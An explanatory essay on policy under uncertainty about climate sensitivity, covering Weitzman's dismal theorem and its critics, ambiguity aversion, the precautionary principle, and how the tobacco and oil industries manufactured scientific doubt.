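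The experiment would be slow, since research they cite suggests that scientists would need about 15 years of data to separate the effect from ordinary variation in the weather. But they point to cases where this kind of learning worked. In the 1960s, people disagreed fiercely about whether pollution was making Norwegian lakes acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions anyway, the water became less acidic within several years, and most of the doubt disappeared. The dispute over passive smoking also faded after heart attacks among non-smokers fell in places that had banned smoking.

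For climate change, the argument is clever but addresses a question that is now largely settled. How much the planet will warm is still uncertain, but van Wijnbergen and Willems set that aside because little can be learned about it by changing emissions. Deep cuts might even slow learning about it, since the effect of carbon dioxide is easier to distinguish from natural variation as the gas accumulates. No single government controls world emissions. The argument works better for local hazards that respond quickly, as the Norwegian lakes did.

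### How fast scientists have learned about climate sensitivity

Friedman's argument requires uncertainty that will shrink. Climate sensitivity provides a long record of how quickly that happens.

In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had only two early climate models to work with. It used their average as its best guess of climate sensitivity and allowed a wide margin for everything the models left out. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2023) traces what came next.

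| Year | Assessment | Likely range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney committee | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 1.3°C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5 to 4°C | 1.5°C |

After 34 years of research, the range was as wide as it had been at the start. It then halved in eight years. (The early ranges had no exact probability attached, whereas the IPCC's later ones have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.)

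The delay was long partly because pollution particles called aerosols cool the planet, hiding an uncertain amount of the warming from carbon dioxide, and because the deep ocean responds very slowly. The breakthrough in 2020 came partly from new data and partly from a better way of combining data. Sherwood and colleagues took evidence from the physics of clouds, the temperature record since the 1800s and the climates of the distant past, and estimated how likely all of it together would be at each possible sensitivity. Low values fitted the combined evidence badly, and high values were hard to explain physically and implied a colder ice age than the one that happened.

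The table gives their result for a slightly simplified measure of sensitivity. In an article on Skeptical Science, they put the likely range for full equilibrium at 2.6 to 4.1°C. They put the chance of a value below 2°C at less than 5%, and the chance of a value above 4.5°C at 6 to 18%.

How much was this learning worth? An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* gives a rough guide. If harm rises in a straight line with climate sensitivity and the cost of cuts rises with their square, the value of waiting for evidence, before counting any irreversible harm, is proportional to

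variance before the evidence − variance after it.

Halving the standard deviation removes three quarters of the variance. If the 1979 and 2021 ranges are comparable, scientists have therefore provided about three quarters of the value of knowing the exact answer. This took 42 years, and emissions continued throughout. The bottom of the range rose by one degree while the top fell by only half a degree, which was mostly bad news for anyone who had hoped that carbon dioxide would prove nearly harmless.

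It is doubtful that there has been further progress since 2021. Several studies have claimed narrower ranges, but Sherwood and Forest think these studies are overconfident. They often use one plausible method and leave out others that would give a different answer.

Some recent work has also cast doubt on a method scientists were relying on. Researchers had fed observed sea temperatures into models of the atmosphere and concluded that the planet had become better at shedding heat in recent decades. *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback* (Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on simulated climates, where the answer could be checked. The method failed to recover the changes it was supposed to measure, and trends over less than about a century were indistinguishable from statistical noise.

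The newest estimates of climate sensitivity still disagree. The blogger Dean Rovang (2026) compares several in *Climate Sensitivity: The Most Contestable Number*. James Hansen and colleagues put sensitivity at 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, based largely on the end of the last ice age. Another team used evidence from the same ice age, corrected for the geographical pattern of temperature change, and got 2.1 to 4.1°C. A 2026 study found that models with sensitivities between 3 and 5°C best match how much heat the planet is now gaining.

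Rovang argues that this hardly affects the case for cutting emissions, because no value in the plausible range makes continued emissions safe. That is a fair point about whether to act, since the value of waiting depends on whether new evidence could change the decision. A narrower range helps little if every value in it leads to the same choice. The exact number still matters for how fast to cut, as Rovang accepts.

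### When research widens the range

Learning does not always reduce uncertainty. The IPCC widened its range for climate sensitivity in 2013, and estimates from the latest generation of climate models vary more than those from earlier generations. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013) argue in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty* that better knowledge of the climate may well increase uncertainty about it.

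Suppose scientists think climate sensitivity has a 90% chance of being 3°C and a 10% chance of being 6°C. The standard deviation is 0.9°C. If a good new study raises the chance of 6°C to 50%, the standard deviation grows to 1.5°C, even though the scientists know more than before. But if their probabilities are consistent, the variance cannot rise on average across all the results the study might produce.

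New evidence can help a government decide whether to act even if it increases uncertainty. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 million in damage and preventing it would cost $30 million. Prevention isn't worth the money if the chance of disaster is 10%, but it is if new evidence raises the estimate to 50%. The outcome is now less certain, so a government that waits for uncertainty to shrink would keep waiting when it should act.

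We may also learn more from future observations if the climate is mild than if it is dangerous. In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) generated artificial temperature and ocean data for climates of known sensitivity under a middle-of-the-road emissions path, then tested how well someone could infer the sensitivity from the data alone.

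If the true value was 3°C, observations up to 2050 narrowed the range by 42%. If it was low, the range was only about 1.2°C wide by 2100. But if it was about 5°C, the range in 2100 was still 2.9°C wide, and the central estimate was off by about 16%. In the least favourable case, the range was 9% wider in 2050 than at the start.

The reason is the deep ocean, which takes about 200 years to respond and accounts for more of the eventual warming when sensitivity is high. Most of the evidence about that part of the warming will not appear until after this century. Bauer and colleagues expect real learning to be slower than in their simulations, because they left out changes in the pattern of warming that would confuse observers.

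Uncertainty about warming over the next few decades may shrink faster, because this warming depends mainly on the upper ocean, which responds within about ten years. When the true sensitivity was assumed to be 3°C, thirty years of data narrowed the range of projected temperatures in 2100 from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C. Waiting could therefore help a town planning flood defences for 2100 more than a government worried about the eventual fate of the ice sheets.

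If reassuring evidence tends to come first, its absence makes a hazard more likely to be real. Suppose a hazard has an even chance of being harmless and that, if it is harmless, research has an 80% chance of confirming this within 20 years. If 20 years pass without that confirmation, the probability that the hazard is real rises from 50% to 83%, yet a government that had promised to act only once the science was settled would still not have acted.

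## What to do when the probabilities themselves are unknown

The calculations so far need a probability for every outcome. For the worst outcomes, those probabilities are often little better than guesses, because nobody has seen such an outcome happen. Some theorists still calculate expected harm but treat the probabilities as uncertain too. Others think governments need a different rule.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

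*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) calculated expected harm with uncertain probabilities and got an infinite answer, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. With the standard utility function described earlier, the answer is proportional to the average of C^(−γ), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that consumes 90% less than we do as it is to us, and 10,000 times as much to one that consumes 99% less.

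Write Y for the natural logarithm of C, so that C^(−γ) = e^(−γY). If Y follows a bell curve with a known average m and a known standard deviation s, then

average of e^(−γY) = e^(−γm + γ²s²/2).

This can be large, but it is finite. Disasters become rare faster than they become worse.

Now suppose that scientists don't know s and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Many values of s fit the data to some degree, and each implies a different bell curve. To get an overall forecast, they should average these curves, giving more weight to the values of s that fit better. The result, called Student's t, looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far more probability at the extremes, because the average includes wide bell curves.

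When the spread of a bell curve is unknown and has to be estimated from ten observations, with a standard neutral assumption about its value, the chance of a result more than five estimated standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3,700. If the spread were known, the chance would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

Student's t has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a very large fall in Y shrinks only as a power of its size, roughly as

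1/|Y|^(n + k),

where n is the number of observations and k reflects what people knew beforehand. But the value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(γ|Y|), and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power. The average is therefore infinite. More observations push the trouble further out but never remove it, since no finite sample contains enough extreme events to settle how common they are.

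Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly everything to make the future slightly safer, which Weitzman did not recommend. He assumed that consumption cannot fall below a floor, which he set by asking how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. He considered values of 100 and 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, by analogy with studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death.

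If γ is 2 and a civilisation-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%, the formula implies that people should pay 83% of their consumption to prevent it when the value is 1,000, but 33% when the value is 100. We could not determine from any evidence which value is closer to the truth.

### Nordhaus's objections

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus objects to Weitzman's assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. The assumption implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them is ruinously expensive.

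Nordhaus also thinks that physics limits how bad warming can get. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica show that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over 400,000 years. If carbon dioxide had caused all of the temperature change, the record would imply a climate sensitivity of about 10.8°C. But warming also released some of the carbon dioxide, so the true sensitivity must be lower. Nordhaus would therefore cut off the distribution at about 12°C, which is enough to stop Weitzman's theorem from applying if harm at 12°C is finite. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature doesn't help much when nobody knows what 12°C of warming would do to civilisation.

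For evidence on how far consumption can fall, Nordhaus looked at 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The chance of output falling to a fraction c of its earlier level was roughly proportional to c^a, where a was about 4.2. Among falls of more than 70%, a was about 2.4.

Nordhaus concluded that these tails are too thin for the theorem to apply. If a were 3, he wrote, γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold is too high by one, because when the cumulative chance is proportional to c^a, the average of C^(−γ) becomes infinite once γ reaches a. A γ of 3 would therefore be enough, or 2.4 for the worst collapses, and economists commonly use values from 1.5 to 4. His data don't rule the theorem out, but they don't support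 it either, since the most extreme observations all come from Liberia and provide little evidence about the whole world losing nearly everything.

Weitzman's estimates for the climate were weaker than his mathematics. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, and arrived at a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus pointed out that if studies use independent evidence, combining them should narrow the range, and averaging their upper limits throws that benefit away. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists saw the studies as rival methods. Nordhaus's view has held up better, because combining independent evidence is how Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the range in 2020. (Their estimate does not include the escaping soil gases.)

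Nordhaus's most useful point for governments is that the theorem doesn't include the effect of any policy. If an asteroid is too big for anyone to deflect, the expected harm from it might be infinite, but spending money on deflection would still be pointless. As with the town's flood wall, the value of an action depends on how much of the worst harm it would prevent.

### Pindyck's cap and Weitzman's reply

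*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) puts an upper limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Zero consumption usually means death, so the value should become very large, but not infinite.

He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of warming. Both give about a 10% chance of passing 4.5°C, but the chance of passing 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. He assumes that T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. Under this very harsh assumption, 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption, compared with 19% in the DICE model.

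The table applies Pindyck's formulas with γ equal to 2. It shows the average value of an extra unit of consumption, where 1 is its value with no warming. In each row, the value stops rising once consumption falls to the level in the left-hand column.

| Value stops rising when consumption falls to | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of normal | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% of normal | 12.5 | 11.9 |
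| 5% of normal | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 1% of normal | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% of normal | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

In the top two rows, the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed forecast because it has more probability at 2 to 4°C. Pindyck concludes that economists pay too much attention to whether a tail is fat, when the whole distribution matters. He adds that we don't need a fat tail to justify insurance against catastrophe. If there is a significant chance of more than 10°C of warming, and 10°C would be catastrophic, we should act quickly.

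The same table also supports Weitzman. With the thin tail, it hardly matters where we put the limit once it is below 10%, but with the fat tail, the answer goes from 12 to 298 depending on the limit, and nobody knows how to choose it. Weitzman's main point in his reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), is that the infinity is easy to remove, but the finite answer then depends on how the economist removed it.

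Weitzman's reply weakens the theorem considerably. He first presented it as a proof that catastrophe outweighs every other consideration, but now treats it as a warning that cost-benefit analyses of climate change are less precise than they look. He accepts that fat tails are a reason for larger emission cuts but do not show how much larger. Nordhaus's position is fairly similar. His *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

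Extreme outcomes can matter greatly even when no infinite values are involved. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5% or less. People routinely insure against unlikely outcomes, as drivers do against serious crashes, though most will not have one this year.

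Nordhaus and Pindyck also object that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. Pindyck imagines twelve equally serious threats, such as nuclear terrorism and an uncontrollable virus. If society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one on its own, it would have to spend 120% of GDP to avoid them all, so it must spend less on each.

Weitzman lists about half a dozen comparable threats, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and says that each deserves its own rough analysis. He thinks climate change is more worrying than most. For example, astronomers know a lot about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and he estimates that a climate catastrophe is thousands of times more likely than such an impact. This answers the objection that his argument would make people equally frightened of everything. But the theorem doesn't solve Pindyck's budget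 problem, which is how a society facing several fat-tailed threats should divide limited money between them.

### Ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Weitzman averaged over everything he was unsure about, including the spread. Many people do not treat unknown probabilities in this way.

Daniel Ellsberg used a thought experiment in 1961 to show that people seem to dislike ambiguity itself, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or black. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both choices, because anyone who thought the second urn had fewer than 50 red balls should prefer that urn when betting on black.

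In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. Instead of one probability for each outcome, the decision-maker has a set of plausible probabilities. For each option, they find the probabilities in the set that make its expected result worst. They then choose the option whose worst expected result is best. This is the *maxmin rule*. In terms of losses,

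choose the option a with the smallest value of: max over p in P of E_p[loss from a],

where P is the set of plausible probabilities and E_p is the expected loss if p is correct.

In the urn example, someone who thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls values a bet on red as if that urn held no red balls, and a bet on black as if it held no black balls. They therefore prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they are betting on.

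The maxmin rule can reverse a decision based on a best guess. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and the government could certainly prevent it by spending 20. Experts' best guess of the probability is 1%, but anything from 0.1% to 5% is plausible. At 1%, the expected loss is 10, so prevention is not worth 20. The maxmin rule uses the worst plausible probability, 5%, which raises the expected loss to 50, so under this rule the government should pay.

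But suppose that prevention might itself cause a loss of 1,000, with a probability that could be as high as 6%. Its largest expected loss is then 20 + 60 = 80, compared with 50 for doing nothing, so the maxmin rule favors doing nothing. This holds whenever the highest plausible probability of that loss is above 3%. Someone who applies the rule to the threat but uses a best guess for the risk from prevention will therefore get a biased answer.

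The example also shows that the maxmin rule's advice depends on the ends of the range and not on the best guess. Raising the best guess from 1% to 4% would not change the advice, but lowering the top of the range from 5% to 1.9% would. A single expert with an extreme opinion can therefore decide the matter if others accept the opinion as plausible. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were following the rule with *some* set of probabilities, but they did not say how a government should get such a set from scientific evidence.

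The maxmin rule does not always avoid ambiguity, however. *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) describes two scientific theories. One gives a catastrophe a probability of 1% and a windfall 5%, and the other reverses these figures. An uninsured investment has an expected gain of 4 under the first theory and an expected loss of 4 under the second. An insured version, whose payoffs do not depend on which theory is right, has an expected loss of 4.5. The maxmin rule narrowly favours the uninsured investment, because its expected loss is at most 4.

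### When dislike of ambiguity reduces prevention

It may seem obvious that people who dislike ambiguity should spend more on prevention. That depends on which theories prevention works under.

Suppose two theories about a hazard are equally credible. The probability of losing 1,000 is 1% under the mild theory and 5% under the severe one. Device A costs 4 and prevents the loss if the mild theory is right, but does nothing if the severe one is. Device B costs 6 and lowers the probability from 5% to 4% if the severe theory is right, but does nothing if the mild one is. The table shows expected losses, including the cost of the device.

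| Option | Mild theory | Severe theory | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Device A | 4 | 54 | 29 | 54 |
| Device B | 16 | 46 | 31 | 46 |

A government that averages the theories should buy A and refuse B, but one that follows the maxmin rule should do the opposite. Dislike of ambiguity therefore strengthens the case for measures that help most if the pessimists are right and weakens it for measures that help most if the optimists are right.

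The economists David Alary, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich studied this in 2013 with a milder rule, under which people give extra weight to theories that are worse for them without ignoring the rest. They found simple conditions under which dislike of ambiguity makes people buy more insurance and spend more on limiting the size of a loss, but less on lowering its probability.

One would expect more insurance, because a measure that limits a loss is most useful when a loss is likely. The effect on measures that lower the probability of a loss is less obvious. Suppose that a household with $100 would lose $80 in an accident, and that a safety device lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point whichever theory is right. The household pays for the device whether or not the accident happens, but with a logarithmic utility function, a dollar is worth five times as much to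 it after an accident as it is otherwise.

If the probability of an accident is 10%, giving up a dollar lowers the household's welfare by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 units on average. If the probability is 50%, it lowers welfare by 3 units. The device reduces the risk equally under both theories, but paying for it lowers welfare more under the pessimistic one, so a household that gives more weight to that theory will buy less safety.

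This effect reverses for deadly risks. Treich found in 2010 that dislike of ambiguity makes people willing to pay more to reduce a risk of death, as long as an extra dollar is worth more to them alive than dead. Someone who will probably die anyway has less reason to save the money. Treich's numerical example suggested that the increase would usually be modest.

The same general condition explains these results. Dislike of ambiguity increases prevention if the net benefit of a little more effort is larger under the theories in which people are worse off, and reduces it if the net benefit is larger under the theories in which they are better off. For a society facing catastrophe, the effect may depend on whether anyone survives, since survivors of a collapse would badly need whatever their ancestors had saved, whereas savings are useless after an extinction.

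Weitzman doubted that economists needed to add a separate dislike of ambiguity. In his model, uncertainty about the probabilities already gives catastrophe more weight in an ordinary expected-welfare calculation. But this result depends on potential losses being nearly unlimited. If the loss is fixed and the only question is whether it will happen, an ordinary calculation uses only the average probability, as with the two engineers who disagreed about the dam. A government that wants the disagreement itself to affect its decision needs a different rule.

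### The precautionary principle

Governments have put a less mathematical response to unknown probabilities, the precautionary principle, into treaties. According to Henry and Henry, the principle goes back to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and entered international politics through conferences on pollution of the North Sea. In 1984, governments meeting in Bremen agreed that coastal states should not wait for proof of harm before acting. At a 1987 conference in London, they spoke of a "precautionary approach" to the most harmful substances, and by 1990 this had become the "Precautionary Principle".

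The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Henry and Henry describe it as a compromise with the United States, which did not accept expensive measures without clear evidence that people were causing the greenhouse effect. This is why the text refers to an "approach" rather than a principle, and protects only cost-effective measures.

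On a modest reading of Principle 15, a government may still decide that a measure is too expensive or would not work, but it may not refuse a worthwhile measure merely because the science is incomplete. Henry and Henry give the example of a local authority that receives uncertain evidence that a building material in a school is dangerous. The easiest course is to ignore the evidence and avoid spending money on uncertain benefits. In their mathematical version of the principle, it is a mistake to consider only options whose outcomes have well-established probabilities, because the best option may be among the others.

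The modest reading of the precautionary principle is hard to reject because it is compatible with calculating expected harm, with the maxmin rule, and with waiting when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. For the same reason, it gives little guidance on how much to do. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich (2008) list three effects from economics that may be consistent with it: the value of avoiding irreversible harm, the effect of expected learning on prevention today, and dislike of ambiguity. As we have seen, the last two can favour less prevention as well as more. Gollier and Treich also warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments may use the principle as cover for protectionism.

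On the strong reading, uncertainty about a serious harm is itself a reason to act, and people who want to do something potentially dangerous must first show that it is safe. Henry and Henry think it is excessive to demand complete proof of harmlessness. They also think the demand is poorly defined, because some dangerous choices, such as a decision not to invest in renewable energy, are not activities that anyone could be asked to prove safe.

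### The charge of incoherence

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids every option, including the precaution. If a regulator delays a new medicine until the company has proved it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. If the regulator approves it early, others may die from side effects. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

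This objection succeeds against a principle that considers one option at a time, but not against the maxmin rule, which compares the options and always recommends at least one. In the example with the dangerous remedy, both choices could have caused a loss of 1,000, but the rule still ranked the one with an expected loss of 50 above the one with an expected loss of 80. Because it compares options, the rule sometimes recommends against the precaution, which supporters of the strong principle may not want.

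The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a different repair in 2006, based on John Rawls's theory of justice. It uses *maximin*, which, unlike the similarly named maxmin rule, ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst *outcome* is least bad. In the example without side effects, the worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of 1,000 and the worst outcome of prevention is a loss of 20, so maximin would recommend prevention even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

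As a general rule, this is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that it would stop someone from flying to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet three conditions taken from Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the amount that the cautious option guarantees.
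- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a policy by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

These restrictions exclude Harsanyi's example, since airlines have good data on crashes and the better job is worth a lot. They also answer Sunstein's objection in many cases. If the precaution might itself lead to an unacceptable outcome, it does not guarantee a tolerable one, so the principle does not apply.

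The restricted principle also has difficulties. Calling an outcome realistic requires a rough judgement about its probability, but the principle is meant for cases where people cannot judge probabilities reliably. A rough judgement may be enough to exclude fantasies, but it won't settle a dispute about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, and such disputes are common with new hazards.

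Gardiner thinks the principle plausibly applies to climate change. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A rich country might give up some growth without much regret, but cheap energy could make an enormous difference to a family without electricity. The principle therefore gives stronger support to cuts that rich countries can easily afford than to cuts that would keep poor countries poor.

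## How industries have used doubt to delay regulation

The arguments so far have assumed that uncertainty reflects what researchers don't know. But a company that sells a dangerous product makes money each year that regulation is delayed, and it can spend some of that money on making the evidence look weaker than it is. *Manufactured doubt* is doubt that an interested party creates or magnifies about a finding to delay action.

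The best evidence of how this works comes from the cigarette and oil industries, because lawsuits and leaks have exposed many of their internal papers. A Project Syndicate commentary describes similar efforts to question research on lead, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene and many pesticides.

### From a demand for proof to no rule

A campaign usually begins with a demand for proof. Research on disease rarely provides it, because scientists can't give people a suspected poison and have to study exposures that have already happened. Suppose one in 1,000 people would normally get a certain cancer, and a chemical doubles that risk. Among 1,000 exposed workers, researchers would expect two cases instead of one. Under the usual standard, which allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, they could report a link only if they found at least four cases. The chance of that is 14%, so 86% of such studies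 would miss a real doubling of the risk, and the manufacturer could truthfully say that each of them found no significant link.

The industry can then pay for research that makes the finding seem less certain. It might fund more small studies like this one, or research into other possible causes of the disease. It might also hire experts in what they call "product defense" to search unwelcome studies for flaws. According to the Project Syndicate commentary, these experts often say only that the evidence is inconclusive, without denying that the product is harmful.

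The next step is publicity. Journalists like to report both sides of a dispute, so a few dissenting scientists can get as much space as a large majority. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that its causes were entirely natural.

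Finally, the industry argues that the remaining uncertainty is a reason to have no rule. In the earlier two-period example, prevention cost 30 units and the harm was 100, so acting immediately was better than never acting if the probability of harm was above 30%. A regulator who insists on 95% certainty would refuse to act at 90% and give up an expected saving of 60 units.

Waiting for better evidence could be the right choice, but only if the evidence is likely to come. A company that keeps the question from being settled makes that less likely, which weakens the best argument for the delay it wants.

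Public health officials have often acted on much less than proof. In 1854, the London doctor John Snow mapped cholera cases, traced them to one water pump and recommended removing its handle. Scientists took another 30 years to identify the bacterium. (The outbreak was already fading when the handle came off, so nobody knows how many lives this saved.)

### The cigarette companies

By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. On 14 December 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to fight the evidence through public relations, as Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts. A few weeks later, the companies ran advertisements in hundreds of newspapers, promising to support research into tobacco and health.

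Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to hand out research money. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes it as a source of lucrative work for scientists willing to cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. Much of the money also went to respectable research on cancer and genetics that had little chance of settling whether cigarettes caused disease. As long as research continued, the companies could say the question was open. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked company papers to show that the industry's lawyers helped choose projects and that scientific merit had little to do with the choice.

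The most famous document is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* suggests the author was a marketing manager named Robert Pittman. The proposal called for advertisements with text defending smoking, and the company later tested versions for its Kool cigarettes on focus groups.

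The memo is a little more ambiguous than a confession of lying, which is how people often read it. The author thought a controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts", and a related document listed the goal of removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes cancer. But the author also admitted that the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people, so doubt was the most it could offer.

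In 2006, after a nine-month trial, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major American cigarette companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking. It is hard to say how long the deception delayed regulation, because governments also had tobacco tax revenue and smokers' votes to consider.

### The oil industry's plan and Luntz's advice

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Joe Walker circulated a draft campaign against it, the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). Walker worked for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association in the United States. The plan's thirteen contributors included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electric utility Southern Company, and members of several think tanks and campaign groups. One contributor, Steve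 Milloy, was from the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which the cigarette company Philip Morris had helped to create.

Opponents of the treaty had mostly argued that it would cost too much. The team agreed, but thought this argument made the United States look selfish, and that raising doubts about the science would put the country in "a stronger moral position". In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of a long-term change caused by humans.

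"Victory" would come when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and when supporters of the treaty seemed out of touch with reality. To get there, the team proposed to:

- recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, and offer them to newspapers and radio stations
- spend $5 million over at least two years on a data centre that would serve as an alternative to the IPCC
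- supply teaching materials to schools, in order to "erect a barrier" against similar treaties in future

The team also listed ways to measure progress, such as the share of news articles that questioned climate science and the number of teachers and members of Congress it had reached. None measured whether climate scientists were becoming more or less certain.

This was a draft written to attract funders, and Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan* notes that it soon leaked. It shows what the team wanted but is poor evidence of what the industry achieved. Some of the contributors may have believed what they wrote, including the claim that most "true climate scientists" agreed with them. Others in the industry knew better. In 1995, an internal paper for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that included Exxon and the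 API, had called the basic science of the greenhouse effect well established and the dissenters' theories unconvincing.

The political consultant Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice in a 2002 memo, quoted in *Manufactured Uncertainty* (2017). He warned that voters would change their minds about global warming if they came to think the science was settled, so Republicans should "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate".

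Luntz wrote that the scientific debate was "closing" but "not yet closed", so he was recommending more emphasis on uncertainty even though he thought it was shrinking. In 2019, he told a committee of senators that he had been wrong about climate change.

Both documents promote only the possibility that warming is harmless or not happening, which lowers expected harm. *Uncertainty is Exxon's friend, but it's not ours* (Lewandowsky, Pancost and Ballard, 2015) argues that such appeals work because they leave out the chance that the problem is worse than expected. In 1998, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. An information kit about uncertainty that left out the top half of that range would have misled people even if every sentence in it were true.

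### What Exxon's scientists projected and what the company told the public

Exxon began its own research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared later temperatures with every available warming projection that the company's scientists had recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Because a good climate model can give a bad forecast if its emissions inputs are wrong, a second test corrected for differences between expected and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

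Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent scientists were predicting. The paper also gives each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature would not change. The company's projections averaged about 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

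Exxon's scientists took some of these projections from outside models and passed them on to their managers. The study therefore shows that the company knew about as much as other experts did, not that it had secret knowledge. Its scientists also reported uncertainty, but an uncertainty of 0.04°C around a figure of 0.20°C leaves little doubt that warming would happen.

The company sounded very different in public. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that an Exxon strategy from 1988–89 was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the World Petroleum Congress in 1997 that the planet was not warming, and that oil and gas would not be responsible if it were. Raymond added that whether governments acted then or 20 years later would make little difference to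 temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. The same year, a Mobil advertisement in the *New York Times* called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could harm the economy.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), Supran and Oreskes classified 187 documents by whether they presented human-caused climate change as real or as doubtful.

| Type of document | Share that accepted human-caused climate change |
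|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 12% |

Of the advertisements, 81% expressed doubt.

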